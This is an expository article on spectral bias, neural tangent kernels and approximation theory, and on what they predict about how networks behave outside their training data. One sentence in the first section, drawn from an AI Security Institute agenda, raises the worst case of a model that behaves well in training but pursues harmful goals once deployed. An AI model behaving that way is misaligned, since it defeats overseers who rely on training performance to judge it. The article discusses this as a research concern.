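# What spectral bias and approximation theory predict about how neural networks generalize off-distribution

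## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Research on spectral bias finds that networks tend to fit smooth, slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. Approximation theory studies how closely a network of a given size can match a function on a bounded region of inputs. Both deal mainly with inputs that resemble the training examples. It is much less clear whether anyone can use them to predict what a trained network will do on inputs that don't.

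Training examples constrain a network only in the region they cover. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with the sine function and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial, which approximates the sine near zero. Between −π and π the two curves differ by at most about 0.007, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. A limited number of noisy measurements between −π and π cannot distinguish the two. Infinitely many other functions fit equally well inside that interval and behave differently outside it, as Aguilar and colleagues also prove formally.

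They then trained the same network design on the sine data twice, once with x as input and once with the pair (sin x, cos x). Inside the window, both networks had an average error of 0.3% of the target's average size. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with the raw input x and stayed at 0.3% with the pair. A third run used the raw input but trained on data from the polynomial. Its error between π and 3π was 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial, almost the same as for the raw-input network trained on the sine (155.9% and 100.6%). The continuation depended heavily on the input format and hardly at all on which function generated the data, as one would expect when the two training sets are nearly identical.

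Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner pick one function among the many that fit the same data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, treats it as a central open problem. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, states that training data determine a model's behavior only on "the narrow slice of inputs they contain", and that inductive biases determine it elsewhere. The agenda attributes these biases to the training algorithm, the network's architecture, the order of the training data, how text is split into tokens, and several other design choices. It describes most current explanations of off-distribution failure in language models, such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut, as "post-hoc stories", and calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure. The worst case it raises is a model that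 behaves as intended throughout training but pursues harmful goals once deployed, so that good performance on the training distribution would give no warning.

### Three kinds of shift

The standard theory of generalization assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not address off-distribution generalization. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025), for example, defines a network's risk as its expected loss under that assumption. "Off-distribution" covers every departure from the assumption, and these departures differ a good deal in how much the training data still determine.

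The mildest shift is a change in how often each type of input appears. Suppose a network that predicts house prices is typically off by 2% for small houses and by 10% for large ones. In a town with nine small houses for every large one, its average error is 2.8%. In a town with the reverse mix, it is 9.2%. The average changes because the mix of houses changes, while the network's prediction for any particular house stays the same. Every test input still lies within the training support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce.

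Unseen combinations of familiar parts are harder. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Even if the collection also contains many green fields, none has a camel in it, so the images don't settle whether the label "camel" should depend on the animal or the sand. The same problem arises with two switches, each set to +1 or −1, if the second is at +1 in every training example. The rules "copy the first switch" and "multiply the two switches" then agree on all the training data but disagree whenever the second switch is at −1. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) treats this as a strong case of off-distribution generalization. In the most extreme form, described in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), the training set contains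 every input from one part of the input space, and the test inputs come from a part with no training examples.

Finally, an input can lie beyond the training range. A network trained on numbers between −3 and 3 may receive a 6. Similarly, a user can always supply a text longer than any in the training set, because training texts have some maximum length no matter how densely we sample them.

A camel in a field and a 6 are both outside the training support, so predicting on either counts as extrapolation. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation error as the expected loss over inputs drawn from outside the support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the training distribution is compatible with any labeling outside the support, so the usual measures of how far the correct labeling has changed between training and test are not well defined there. Enough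 data from the training distribution would in principle settle the right answer for every input when only the proportions change, but no amount would settle it for unseen combinations or out-of-range inputs.

### Functions as sums of frequencies

Spectral bias is a claim about the frequencies that make up a function. Take inputs that lie on a circle, each described by an angle θ. The function sin(4θ) rises and falls four times in one trip around the circle, and sin(14θ) does so fourteen times. Their sum,

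f(θ) = sin(4θ) + sin(14θ),

looks like a broad wave with a fine ripple on it.

Someone who had only the summed curve could still recover its parts. Multiply f by sin(4θ) and average the result around the circle. The product of two different waves averages to zero, while sin(4θ) times itself averages to one half, so doubling the average gives the amount of sin(4θ) in f, which here is 1. Repeating this for every whole-number frequency k, with cosines as well as sines, gives the Fourier decomposition:

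f(θ) = a₀ + Σₖ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ).

Any reasonably smooth function on the circle has a Fourier series. Gentle curves have nearly all their weight at small values of the frequency k, while sharp corners and jumps need large ones. "Frequency" here means how quickly the output changes as the input changes. It doesn't directly describe fine texture inside an image, which is a property of a single input.

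In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a sum of two sine waves with these same frequencies, 4 and 14. The network had fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), but it took about 22,000 to fit the faster one as well.

### Gradient descent and the neural tangent kernel

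To explain that gap, we need to look more closely at what a training step does. A network consists of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, max{x, 0}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The graph of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases. With a single input, it is a chain of straight segments.

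A loss function measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the desired ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters w a small distance in the direction in which the loss f falls fastest:

w_new = w − h ∇f(w),

where h is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, each step usually estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples.

All of a network's outputs depend on the same parameters, so a step that corrects one output also moves others. Write Φ(x, w) for the output at input x, and consider a step on a single example x′ where the output is too high by an amount e. With half the squared error as the loss, the step changes the parameters by −h·e·∇Φ(x′, w), the gradient being taken with respect to w. If the step is small, the output at any other input x changes by approximately −h·e·K(x, x′), where

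K(x, x′) = ∇Φ(x, w) · ∇Φ(x′, w).

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced. It determines how training on one region of the input space changes the outputs elsewhere, including far from the training data. For example, the linear model Φ = w·x has the kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′, so a training step that raises the output at x = 1 by 0.1 also raises the output at x = 10 by 1, even if no training example is near 10.

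A kernel is a symmetric function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and any matrix of its values on a finite set of inputs must be positive semidefinite. A kernel method's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, with the weights chosen to fit the data. An ordinary network's NTK changes as its parameters change, but Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A very wide network therefore behaves much like a kernel method, which mathematicians can analyze in detail. Real networks have finite width and their kernels do change, so experiments have to establish how far results from the infinite-width limit apply to them.

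The analysis breaks the target function into the kernel's eigenfunctions. Applying a kernel K to a function g replaces its value at each x with the average of K(x, x′)·g(x′) over the training inputs x′. An eigenfunction is a function that this operation only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. When the kernel is fixed, gradient descent on the squared error learns each eigenfunction's share of the target separately, and faster when its eigenvalue is larger. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the term "spectral bias" for this difference in speed.

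The link to Fourier's waves comes from a special case. Basri and colleagues show that when the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. They also show that the low frequencies have the larger eigenvalues if the network's units include the added constant. But the eigenfunctions depend on an average over the training inputs, so a different spread of data generally produces different eigenfunctions. In that case, "low frequencies first" only loosely describes what the network learns early.

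### Form, size and correctness

A claim to predict off-distribution behavior can be about at least three things: the form of the output, such as a straight line or a constant; the size of the error; or whether the output is right, meaning that it follows the rule the examples were meant to convey. A theorem or experiment that addresses one of these well may leave the others open.

A network's output can be predictable and still wrong, as the function x² shows. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on x² for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them out to −6 and 6. The fit was almost exact inside the training range. Beyond it, a ReLU network extends its last straight segment. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network continues along roughly 6x − 9. This line gives 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36, and 51 at x = 10, where the correct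 value is 100. The gap between the line and x² is (x − 3)², so the network is wrong at every point past 3, even though anyone who knows the target can work out the form of the output and the size of the error before running it. ReLU networks behave similarly on other functions. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the networks' outputs just outside the training range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

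If the target is |x| instead, the same mechanism gives the right answer. Rocha and colleagues report essentially zero error far outside the training range, because |x| continues in straight lines. Since the network does the same thing in both cases and only the target differs, we can't tell from a theory of networks alone whether an extrapolated answer is correct. We also need an assumption about how the true function continues.

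A small error is also weak evidence that a network has learned the rule. Networks that use the sigmoid, an activation that flattens out at both ends, have outputs that level off far from the data. If the true function also levels off there, the error stays small even though, as Rocha and colleagues note, the network learned nothing about that region. Similarly, networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift toward one constant output as inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in some respects than extreme outputs, because a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion.

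Classification changes which of the questions matter most. A classifier has to return a label from a fixed list, so the form of its output is hardly in doubt, and its label for a single image is either right or wrong. For the camel in the green field, getting the label right depends almost entirely on whether the network learned to recognize the animal or the desert.

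## Why networks learn low frequencies first

In the summer of 2018, two groups independently reported that networks fit the low frequencies in their data before the high ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues called this spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), and Xu, Zhang and Xiao called it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018). Both names are still in use.

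### The first experiments

Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves. The frequencies ran from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and the training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Every 100 training steps, they computed how much of each wave the network's output contained. The network learned the waves in order from lowest to highest frequency. It did so again in a second run, where the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest and the high-frequency waves accounted for most of the loss. The order therefore can't be explained by the network first fitting whatever would reduce the loss most.

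They also shifted the parameters of a trained network in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the output deteriorated at much smaller shifts than the low-frequency parts. This suggests that a network can produce high frequencies only when its parameters are set precisely.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao used a different activation, the smooth S-shaped tanh, and a target with jumps, sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x rounded to the nearest multiple of 2. The main frequencies again converged from low to high. They also tested MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. Each image has hundreds or thousands of input values, far too many for a full Fourier decomposition, so they measured frequency only along the direction in which the images vary most. The low frequencies also came first along that direction.

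Evidence from one direction out of hundreds is weak, so *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) added a cruder test that uses all directions at once. The test averages each image's label with the labels of similar images, then treats the result as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. Networks, including VGG16, a large image network of the time, matched the low-frequency part much sooner. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) later measured the bias in more modern image classifiers.

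Not every method of gradual fitting starts with low frequencies. *Frequency Principle* compares networks with the Jacobi method, which solves equations by repeated correction. On a Poisson equation, a type common in physics and engineering, the Jacobi method removed high-frequency errors first, the opposite of a network. So the order must come from something specific to networks and how they train. Training a network briefly and then passing its output to the Jacobi method solved the equation fastest.

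### Eigenvalues as learning speeds

Suppose the neural tangent kernel K stays fixed, as it does in the limit of infinite width. Let e(x) be the network's error at input x, and write η for the learning rate (h in the earlier formula). One step of gradient descent on all the training examples changes the error to

e_new(x) = e(x) − η · [average over training inputs x′ of K(x, x′) e(x′)].

Now suppose that the error is some multiple c of an eigenfunction φ_k. By the definition of an eigenfunction, the average in brackets is λ_k · c · φ_k(x), where λ_k is the eigenvalue. The step therefore replaces c with (1 − ηλ_k)c and leaves the shape of the error alone. Any error on the training points is a sum of eigenfunctions, and each shrinks independently of the others. After t small steps, the amount of eigenfunction k that remains is

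c_k(t) = c_k(0) · (1 − ηλ_k)^t ≈ c_k(0) · e^(−ηλ_k t).

*Spectral methods* (2026) presents this formula as an explanation of spectral bias when the kernel has larger eigenvalues for lower frequencies. The formula also explains the result with waves of different sizes, because a wave's size affects only the starting error c_k(0). A wave ten times as large still takes the same number of steps to lose 99% of its error.

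Suppose λ_k falls as 1/k² and the learning rate is set so that the error at frequency 1 drops to 1% of its original value in 100 steps.

| Frequency | Steps to reach 1% error | Error left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 32% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 83% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 95% |

After 100 steps the network has nearly learned frequency 1 and has barely started on frequency 10. A higher learning rate speeds up both but can't close the gap. If ηλ₁ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and the error at frequency 1 grows without limit. Keeping ηλ₁ below 2 also keeps ηλ₁₀ below 0.02, so frequency 10 needs at least about 230 steps, while a well-chosen rate could remove the error at frequency 1 in a single step.

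The 1/k² rule comes from Basri and colleagues, who calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with inputs spread evenly around a circle. The rule holds closely from frequency 3 upward. Frequency 1 has a larger eigenvalue than the rule gives, so the ratio between the eigenvalues at frequencies 1 and 10 is about 217 instead of 100. They then trained real networks on single waves and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. Training time grew as frequency to the power 1.94 in both a two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers, and to the power 2.11 in a ten-layer residual network (one with connections that skip layers). These exponents are close to the predicted 2, although the networks had finite width and two of them were deep.

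Their demonstration with frequencies 4 and 14 fits the theory less well. The eigenvalues imply that the faster wave takes about 15 times as long to learn, but it took about 440 times. They offered the demonstration as an illustration and did not set a common error threshold for the two waves, so the timed runs are better evidence. Still, the theory predicts the order of learning more reliably than the exact number of epochs.

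### Input dimension and uneven data

High frequencies become harder to learn as the number of inputs grows. For data spread evenly over a sphere in d coordinates, the time to learn frequency κ grows as κ^d once κ is large. On an ordinary sphere, with three coordinates, Basri and colleagues measured exponents of 2.87 and 3.13. With ten coordinates, doubling the frequency would multiply the training time by 1,024. (Their 2019 paper sometimes gives the exponent as the dimension of the sphere's surface, which is one too low for their own measurements.)

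The number of inputs in an image is far larger than any frequency worth considering, so images need a different estimate. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that the number of independent patterns grows steeply with their degree, which is the number of inputs multiplied together. A network can't learn more independent patterns than it has training examples. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which make about 308,000 products of two pixels, but the training set has only 60,000 images. A kernel that treats all directions in the input space alike therefore can't learn every pattern of degree two, let alone those of higher degree.

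Real data are also unevenly distributed. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), Basri, Galun and colleagues divided the circle into regions with different densities of training data. They proved that the time to learn frequency κ everywhere is at most of order κ²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the density in the sparsest region. In an experiment, regions with densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 had learning speeds in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. For inputs with d coordinates, they conjecture that the time is of order κ^d/p*. Their tests on a sphere support this only roughly. The network learned about three times as fast on a hemisphere with four times the density, and they attribute the discrepancy to sampling effects. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias exists for nonuniform data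 more generally.

Networks therefore learn low frequencies first within a region of even data density, but not always across regions. If one region has 16 times as much data as another, the network learns frequency 4 in the dense region in about the time it needs for frequency 1 in the sparse one. If the exponential formula applies locally, when a wave's error in the dense region has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error for the same wave in the sparse region is still at about 75%.

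This gives a rough forecast for shifts that change only how common different inputs are. A network that stopped training early will do worse when rare inputs become common, because it has fitted them less completely. Uneven data density also makes early stopping less effective against noise. Basri and colleagues note that by the time the network has learned the low-frequency signal where data are scarce, it may already have fitted high-frequency noise where data are plentiful. Where the density is zero, κ²/p has no finite value, so the theory does not predict a learning time.

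### What the proofs cover

Cao and colleagues proved a version of the exponential law for two-layer ReLU networks of finite width. It applies to any target with bounded values and any distribution of inputs on a sphere. If the network is wide enough and has enough examples, the error along the leading eigenfunctions shrinks to a small remainder, at least as fast as the law predicts for the smallest of their eigenvalues. Eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues also require fewer examples and a narrower network. A network too small to fit the whole target can therefore still learn its low-frequency part. The theorem bounds the error only at the training points, and its proof relies on the kernel staying nearly fixed.

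In *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019) analyzed training without using the kernel. They proved that early in training, frequencies above a cutoff q account for at most a fraction C/q^m of the change in the loss, where C is a constant and m depends on the smoothness of the activation. Changing a parameter of a smooth network changes its output by a smooth function of the input, and smooth functions have little weight at high frequencies. They proved similar bounds for later periods in which the error at least halves, and for the final approach to a perfect fit.

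These theorems apply to networks of any depth, but their results depend on the activation function. For tanh, m can be as large as one likes. For ReLU, only the early-stage result with squared error holds, and only with m = 1, even though Luo and colleagues list ReLU among the activations their theory covers. The final-stage result requires every small change in the parameters to change the network's output, which isn't true of networks with redundant parameters. The theorems also don't give a value for C, so they can't be used to calculate the frequency at which learning becomes slow. They cut off both the network and the target outside a bounded region before taking frequencies, so they imply nothing about the network's behavior outside that region.

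*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) extends the exponential law beyond the training points. It compares a real network, with finite width and finitely many examples, to an idealized kernel method with infinite width and infinitely many examples. In the idealized method, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks at exactly its own rate. Bowman and Montúfar proved that the network stays close to the kernel method up to a stopping time T if the width is of order T⁴/ε² and the number of examples is of order T²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε sets the accuracy. The result covers deep, convolutional and residual networks, but its smoothness assumption excludes ReLU.

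Because of the stopping time, the width sufficient to guarantee learning increases steeply with frequency. To learn down to eigenvalue λ, this width grows as 1/λ⁸, so if eigenvalues fall as 1/k² with frequency k, doubling the highest frequency multiplies the width by 65,536. The proof works with this width, but real networks may need much less.

Bowman and Montúfar write that the bias holds over the entire input space. That phrase is easy to misread, because they assume that the training distribution gives some weight to every part of the space. Their "entire input space" is thus the training support. They also measure error as an average over the training distribution:

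average squared error = ∫ e(x)² dρ(x),

where ρ is that distribution. Suppose this average is 0.01. A region that receives one input in 10,000 could then have an average squared error of up to 100, and a region that receives none could have any error whatsoever. The theorem takes us from the training points to new inputs drawn from the same distribution, and nothing follows from it outside the support. Even inside the support, forecasting the error after a shift takes a separate calculation that includes the test distribution.

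### Changing the bias

The error at frequency k shrinks at the rate ηλ_k, where η is the learning rate and λ_k is the eigenvalue for that frequency, so researchers can change the order in which a network learns frequencies by changing the loss, the optimizer or the eigenvalues.

Changing the loss can remove or reverse the bias toward low frequencies. Suppose we penalize errors in the network's slope instead of its value. The slope of sin kθ has k times the amplitude of the wave itself, so this multiplies the squared error at frequency k by k², and the learning rate for that frequency becomes ηλ_k k². If λ_k falls as 1/k², all frequencies now train at the same speed. Under the same assumption, penalizing errors in curvature gives a factor of k⁴, so higher frequencies train faster. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists training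 with such losses, called Sobolev norms, and choosing the starting parameters with frequency in mind among the ways to tune the bias.

Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step. With the right matrix, the step divides each component of the error by its eigenvalue, so every component with a nonzero eigenvalue shrinks equally fast. The full matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too large for most networks, so practical methods approximate it. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) summarizes work by Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues (2026), who studied how the optimizer, loss, activation and architecture together produce spectral bias in networks that solve physical equations, and drew up guidelines for reducing it.

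The activation affects the eigenvalues. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the bias is weaker with ReLU than with smooth activations, because every ReLU unit has a kink and kinks contain high frequencies. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn their one-variable activation functions, which other networks fix in advance. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* describes this as a way to control which frequencies a network can easily produce. Depth matters too. Basri and colleagues found in 2020 that the kernels of deep networks learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, though the usual slowdown returns at high frequencies.

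Fourier input features have the most dramatic effect. Instead of the number x, the network receives many waves sin(wx + b), with random frequencies w and random offsets b. If the frequencies w follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the average similarity between two inputs is

K(x, x′) = ½ cos(μ(x − x′)) · e^(−σ²(x − x′)²/2).

This kernel's Fourier weight is concentrated around frequency μ. With μ = 0, the low frequencies have the largest eigenvalues, as usual. With μ = 20 and a small spread, a model with this kernel learns frequency 20 before frequency 1. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) uses features of this kind to argue that networks are biased toward the main patterns of variation in their inputs, and that low-frequency bias is one case of this. Its derivation covers very deep networks whose behavior is close to linear.

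Rahaman and colleagues found a related effect in 2018. They placed their training inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained the network to learn waves that ran along the curve. The network learned the fast waves sooner when the curve had more petals. The curve swings in and out many times, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. The term "low frequency" should therefore be interpreted with caution for real data, because the same pattern can be fast in one representation of the inputs and slow in another, and the network's bias depends on the representation it receives. The sine experiment by Aguilar and colleagues shows that the choice of representation can also change what the network does beyond the training range.

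Reducing the bias doesn't always improve results. *FreIE* (2025) reports that spectral bias is widespread in time-series models, but that changing the activation function did not help them, although it weakens the bias in simple two-layer networks. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) examines networks that map one function to another, such as the starting state of a fluid to a later state. On artificial data, these networks had smaller errors on low-frequency components, but the weight the loss gave each component competed with this effect. On data from three physical equations, spectral bias could not explain why the network overfitted the data from one equation more than the data from the other two.

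### When the kernel changes during training

The exponential formula assumes that the eigenvalues stay the same throughout training. In many networks they change because the network learns features, meaning that its inner units become more sensitive to the properties of the input that matter for the task.

A very small network shows how this happens. Let the output be a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with two independent inputs of equal variance and four parameters, all of which start at 0.1. The kernel is

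K(x, x′) = (a₁² + b₁²) x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²) x₂x₂′.

Both inputs begin with the same factor, 0.02, so the fixed-kernel theory predicts that the network will learn both at the same slow speed. If the target is x₁, training raises a₁ and b₁ to 1 and moves a₂ and b₂ toward 0. The factor for x₁ then grows a hundredfold, to 2, while the factor for x₂ falls nearly to 0. By the end of training, the kernel strongly favors the input that the target uses, a preference that could not be predicted from the initial kernel.

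Larger networks can also learn which directions in the input space matter. The starting kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, which is why learning is so slow when the input has many coordinates. If the target depends on only one direction, a network that finds it has an easier, one-dimensional problem to solve, and the fixed-kernel estimate is too pessimistic. Bowman and Montúfar acknowledge "compelling evidence" that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, but say that their framework doesn't cover this. Cao and colleagues note the same limitation for their theorem. The bounds of Luo and colleagues don't depend on a fixed kernel, so they still hold when the network learns features, but they don't predict learning times.

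### The order of learning and the function finally learned

According to the exponential formula, a network that trains long enough fits every pattern with a positive eigenvalue, including the fast ones, so the order matters mainly if training stops early. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a wave to the labels of MNIST images as noise. The network fitted a slow wave quickly, which raised its error on the true labels. When the wave was fast, the network learned the true labels first, and its error on held-out images reached a low point early, then rose as the network began to fit the noise.

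The kernel's eigenvalues also affect what a fully trained network outputs between its training points. Suppose a network is trained to fit cos θ at eight evenly spaced points on a circle. At those points, cos 7θ, cos 9θ, cos 15θ and infinitely many other waves have exactly the same values as cos θ, so the network can't learn one before another. Between the points, the waves differ. With a fixed kernel and an initial output of zero, gradient descent ends with a mixture of them in which each wave's share is proportional to its eigenvalue. If eigenvalues fall as 1/k², about 95% of the mixture is cos θ and about 2% is cos 7θ.

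Of all the functions that match the data, this mixture minimizes the sum of c_k²/λ_k, where c_k is the amount of wave k and λ_k is its eigenvalue. The sum penalizes high frequencies because their eigenvalues are small. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) similarly describes the effect of spectral bias as a preference for smooth functions that resembles an explicit penalty. So the eigenvalues determine both how fast the network learns each wave and which function it learns among those that fit the data equally well.

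That choice also depends on where training begins. If the network's initial output is cos 7θ − cos θ, it equals zero at all eight points. Fixed-kernel training leaves this part of the output unchanged, so it remains in the final function. Xu, Zhang and Xiao observed something similar in real networks. They trained two networks on a staircase function, one with small random initial parameters and the other with initial parameters about a hundred times as large. Both fit the training data. The network with small initial parameters also did well at the test points in between, but the other fluctuated widely there, as it had before training.

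A preference for low frequencies gives the right answer only if the true function is also smooth. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on data with a stretch missing, and the network filled the gap with a slow wave where a person might have drawn a more direct curve. *Frequency Principle* gives the parity function as an example of a target that is not smooth. The function's output flips whenever any single input flips. Its weight is at high frequencies, and networks generalize poorly on it.

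Away from the training support, even the form of the learned function can vary from run to run. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks to sort points on the flower-shaped curve into two classes. The networks differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the curve, but they assigned large parts of the surrounding plane to different classes.

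## What universal approximation theorems and rates guarantee

Approximation theory studies how closely a network could match a function, and how large it would have to be, if its parameters could be chosen freely rather than learned through training. Its results are precise, but most apply only to a bounded region of inputs, and they concern the best network of a given kind, which training may never find.

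### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko, Funahashi, and Hornik with two colleagues independently proved the first versions of the theorem in 1989, for activations shaped like the sigmoid. Petersen and Zech give a version that covers practically every activation in use. Suppose the activation is continuous, or has only finitely many jumps and stays finite on every bounded interval, and suppose it is not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f, every closed and bounded region K, and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network g with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) such that

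|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

A one-layer network with a polynomial activation of degree m cannot approximate every continuous function, because the network is itself a polynomial of degree at most m, no matter how many units it has.

The proof for smooth activations depends on the region being bounded. Subtracting one unit from another whose weight differs by a small amount δ, then dividing by δ, gives something close to a constant times x when both weights are near zero. Similar combinations of more units give x², x³ and so on, so one hidden layer can approximate any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But the approximation of x has an error of up to δx²/2 times the largest second derivative of the activation. Shrinking δ makes this bound as small as we like on K, but for any fixed δ it is 10,000 times larger at x = 100 than at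 x = 1.

The theorem fixes K and ε before choosing the network g, so a larger region may need a different network, and nothing restricts g outside K. The sine and its Taylor polynomial nearly coincide between −π and π. Both are continuous, so the theorem guarantees a good approximating network for each on any larger interval and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

It also guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, separate the ways in which a trained network can fall short. Its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

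approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error.

The approximation error is how far the best network of the chosen size falls short of the target function. The statistical error comes from training on a finite sample instead of the whole distribution, and the optimization error comes from stopping short of the best fit to that sample. The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough network can make the approximation error small, but it does not address the other two. Even a bound on all three would apply only to the expected loss on the training distribution.

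### How fast the error falls as networks grow

An approximation rate relates the best achievable error to the size of the network. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments, which lets us derive a rate for these networks.

Take a segment that meets a smooth function f at both ends of an interval from a to a + h. Let e be the difference between f and the segment. It is zero at both ends, and because a straight line has no curvature, e″ = f″. Now pick any point x in between, and choose c so that the parabola c(t − a)(t − a − h) equals e at t = x. The difference between e and this parabola is zero at three points: a, x and a + h. Its slope must therefore vanish at least twice, and its second derivative at least once, at some point ξ. There f″(ξ) = 2c, which gives

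e(x) = ½ f″(ξ)(x − a)(x − a − h).

The product of the two brackets is largest in size at the midpoint, where it is h²/4. The error is therefore at most

h² · max|f″| / 8.

Halving the segment width cuts this bound to a quarter. For sin kx, the largest second derivative is k², so segments up to about 0.28/k wide keep the error within 0.01. Covering the circle takes about 22 segments at frequency 1 and about 311 at frequency 14.

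With d inputs, dividing the unit cube into cells of side h gives (1/h)^d cells. The error in each cell is still proportional to h², so reaching an error of ε takes a number of cells proportional to ε^(−d/2). Halving the error multiplies the number of cells by 1.4 with one input, by 32 with ten, and by about 10¹⁵ with a hundred. This exponential growth in d is called the curse of dimensionality.

Smoother functions need fewer cells, because a polynomial of higher degree can follow them more closely within each cell. If f has n bounded derivatives, the number falls to about ε^(−d/n). ReLU networks have only flat pieces, but Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that they can achieve nearly the same rate by using depth to square numbers. His construction starts with a tooth-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval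 and falls back to 0 on the second. Three ReLU units can compute it. Applying it to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so s applications give a sawtooth g_s with 2^(s−1) teeth. The sum

x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − g_m(x)/4^m

is exactly the chain of 2^m equal segments that follows x². Its largest error is 2^(−2m−2), in agreement with the h² bound. With m = 10, a few dozen units arranged in layers produce 1,024 segments and an error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A network with one hidden layer would need about a thousand units for as many segments.

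A network that can square can also multiply, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and with multiplication it can imitate a different polynomial in each cell. Yarotsky concluded that at most

c · ε^(−d/n) · (ln(1/ε) + 1)

weights are enough for every function on the unit cube whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1, where c depends on d and n. He also proved that a single architecture for this whole class needs at least about ε^(−d/(2n)) weights. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* shows how close later work came to that floor. As this 2019 paper recounts, Yarotsky proved in 2018 that very deep networks with W weights can achieve an error of order ω(W^(−2/d)), where ω(r) is the most that the function can change over a distance r. For functions with limited slope, this matches the lower bound. Depth therefore helps, but the number of inputs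 stays in the exponent.

The same paper extends the result to cubes of any size, so in principle we could choose one large enough to include the unfamiliar inputs we expect. But if the inputs have d dimensions, a cube twice as wide holds 2^d times as many cells of the same size, and we would still have to know the function throughout the larger cube.

### Barron's bound and the cost of high frequencies

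In 1993 Andrew Barron found a class of functions for which the rate does not depend on the number of inputs. Write f̂(ω) for the amount of frequency ω in f, where ω has one component for each input, and define

C_f = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω.

This multiplies the amount of each frequency by the frequency itself and adds up the results. Barron proved that if C_f is finite, some network with one hidden layer of N sigmoid units has a root-mean-square error of at most

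2r · C_f / √N

on a ball of radius r. The average can use any distribution of inputs within the ball. A different distribution may call for a different network, though, so a network that meets the bound on the training distribution need not meet it after a shift.

The rate 1/√N comes from random sampling. Fourier decomposition lets us write f as a weighted mixture of waves that each vary in only one direction. We can build each wave from sigmoid steps, and a faster wave needs more of them. This expresses f as an average over a large population of units. If we draw N of these units at random, their average differs from f by about 1/√N, just as the error of an opinion poll shrinks with the number of people asked. The rate doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of inputs.

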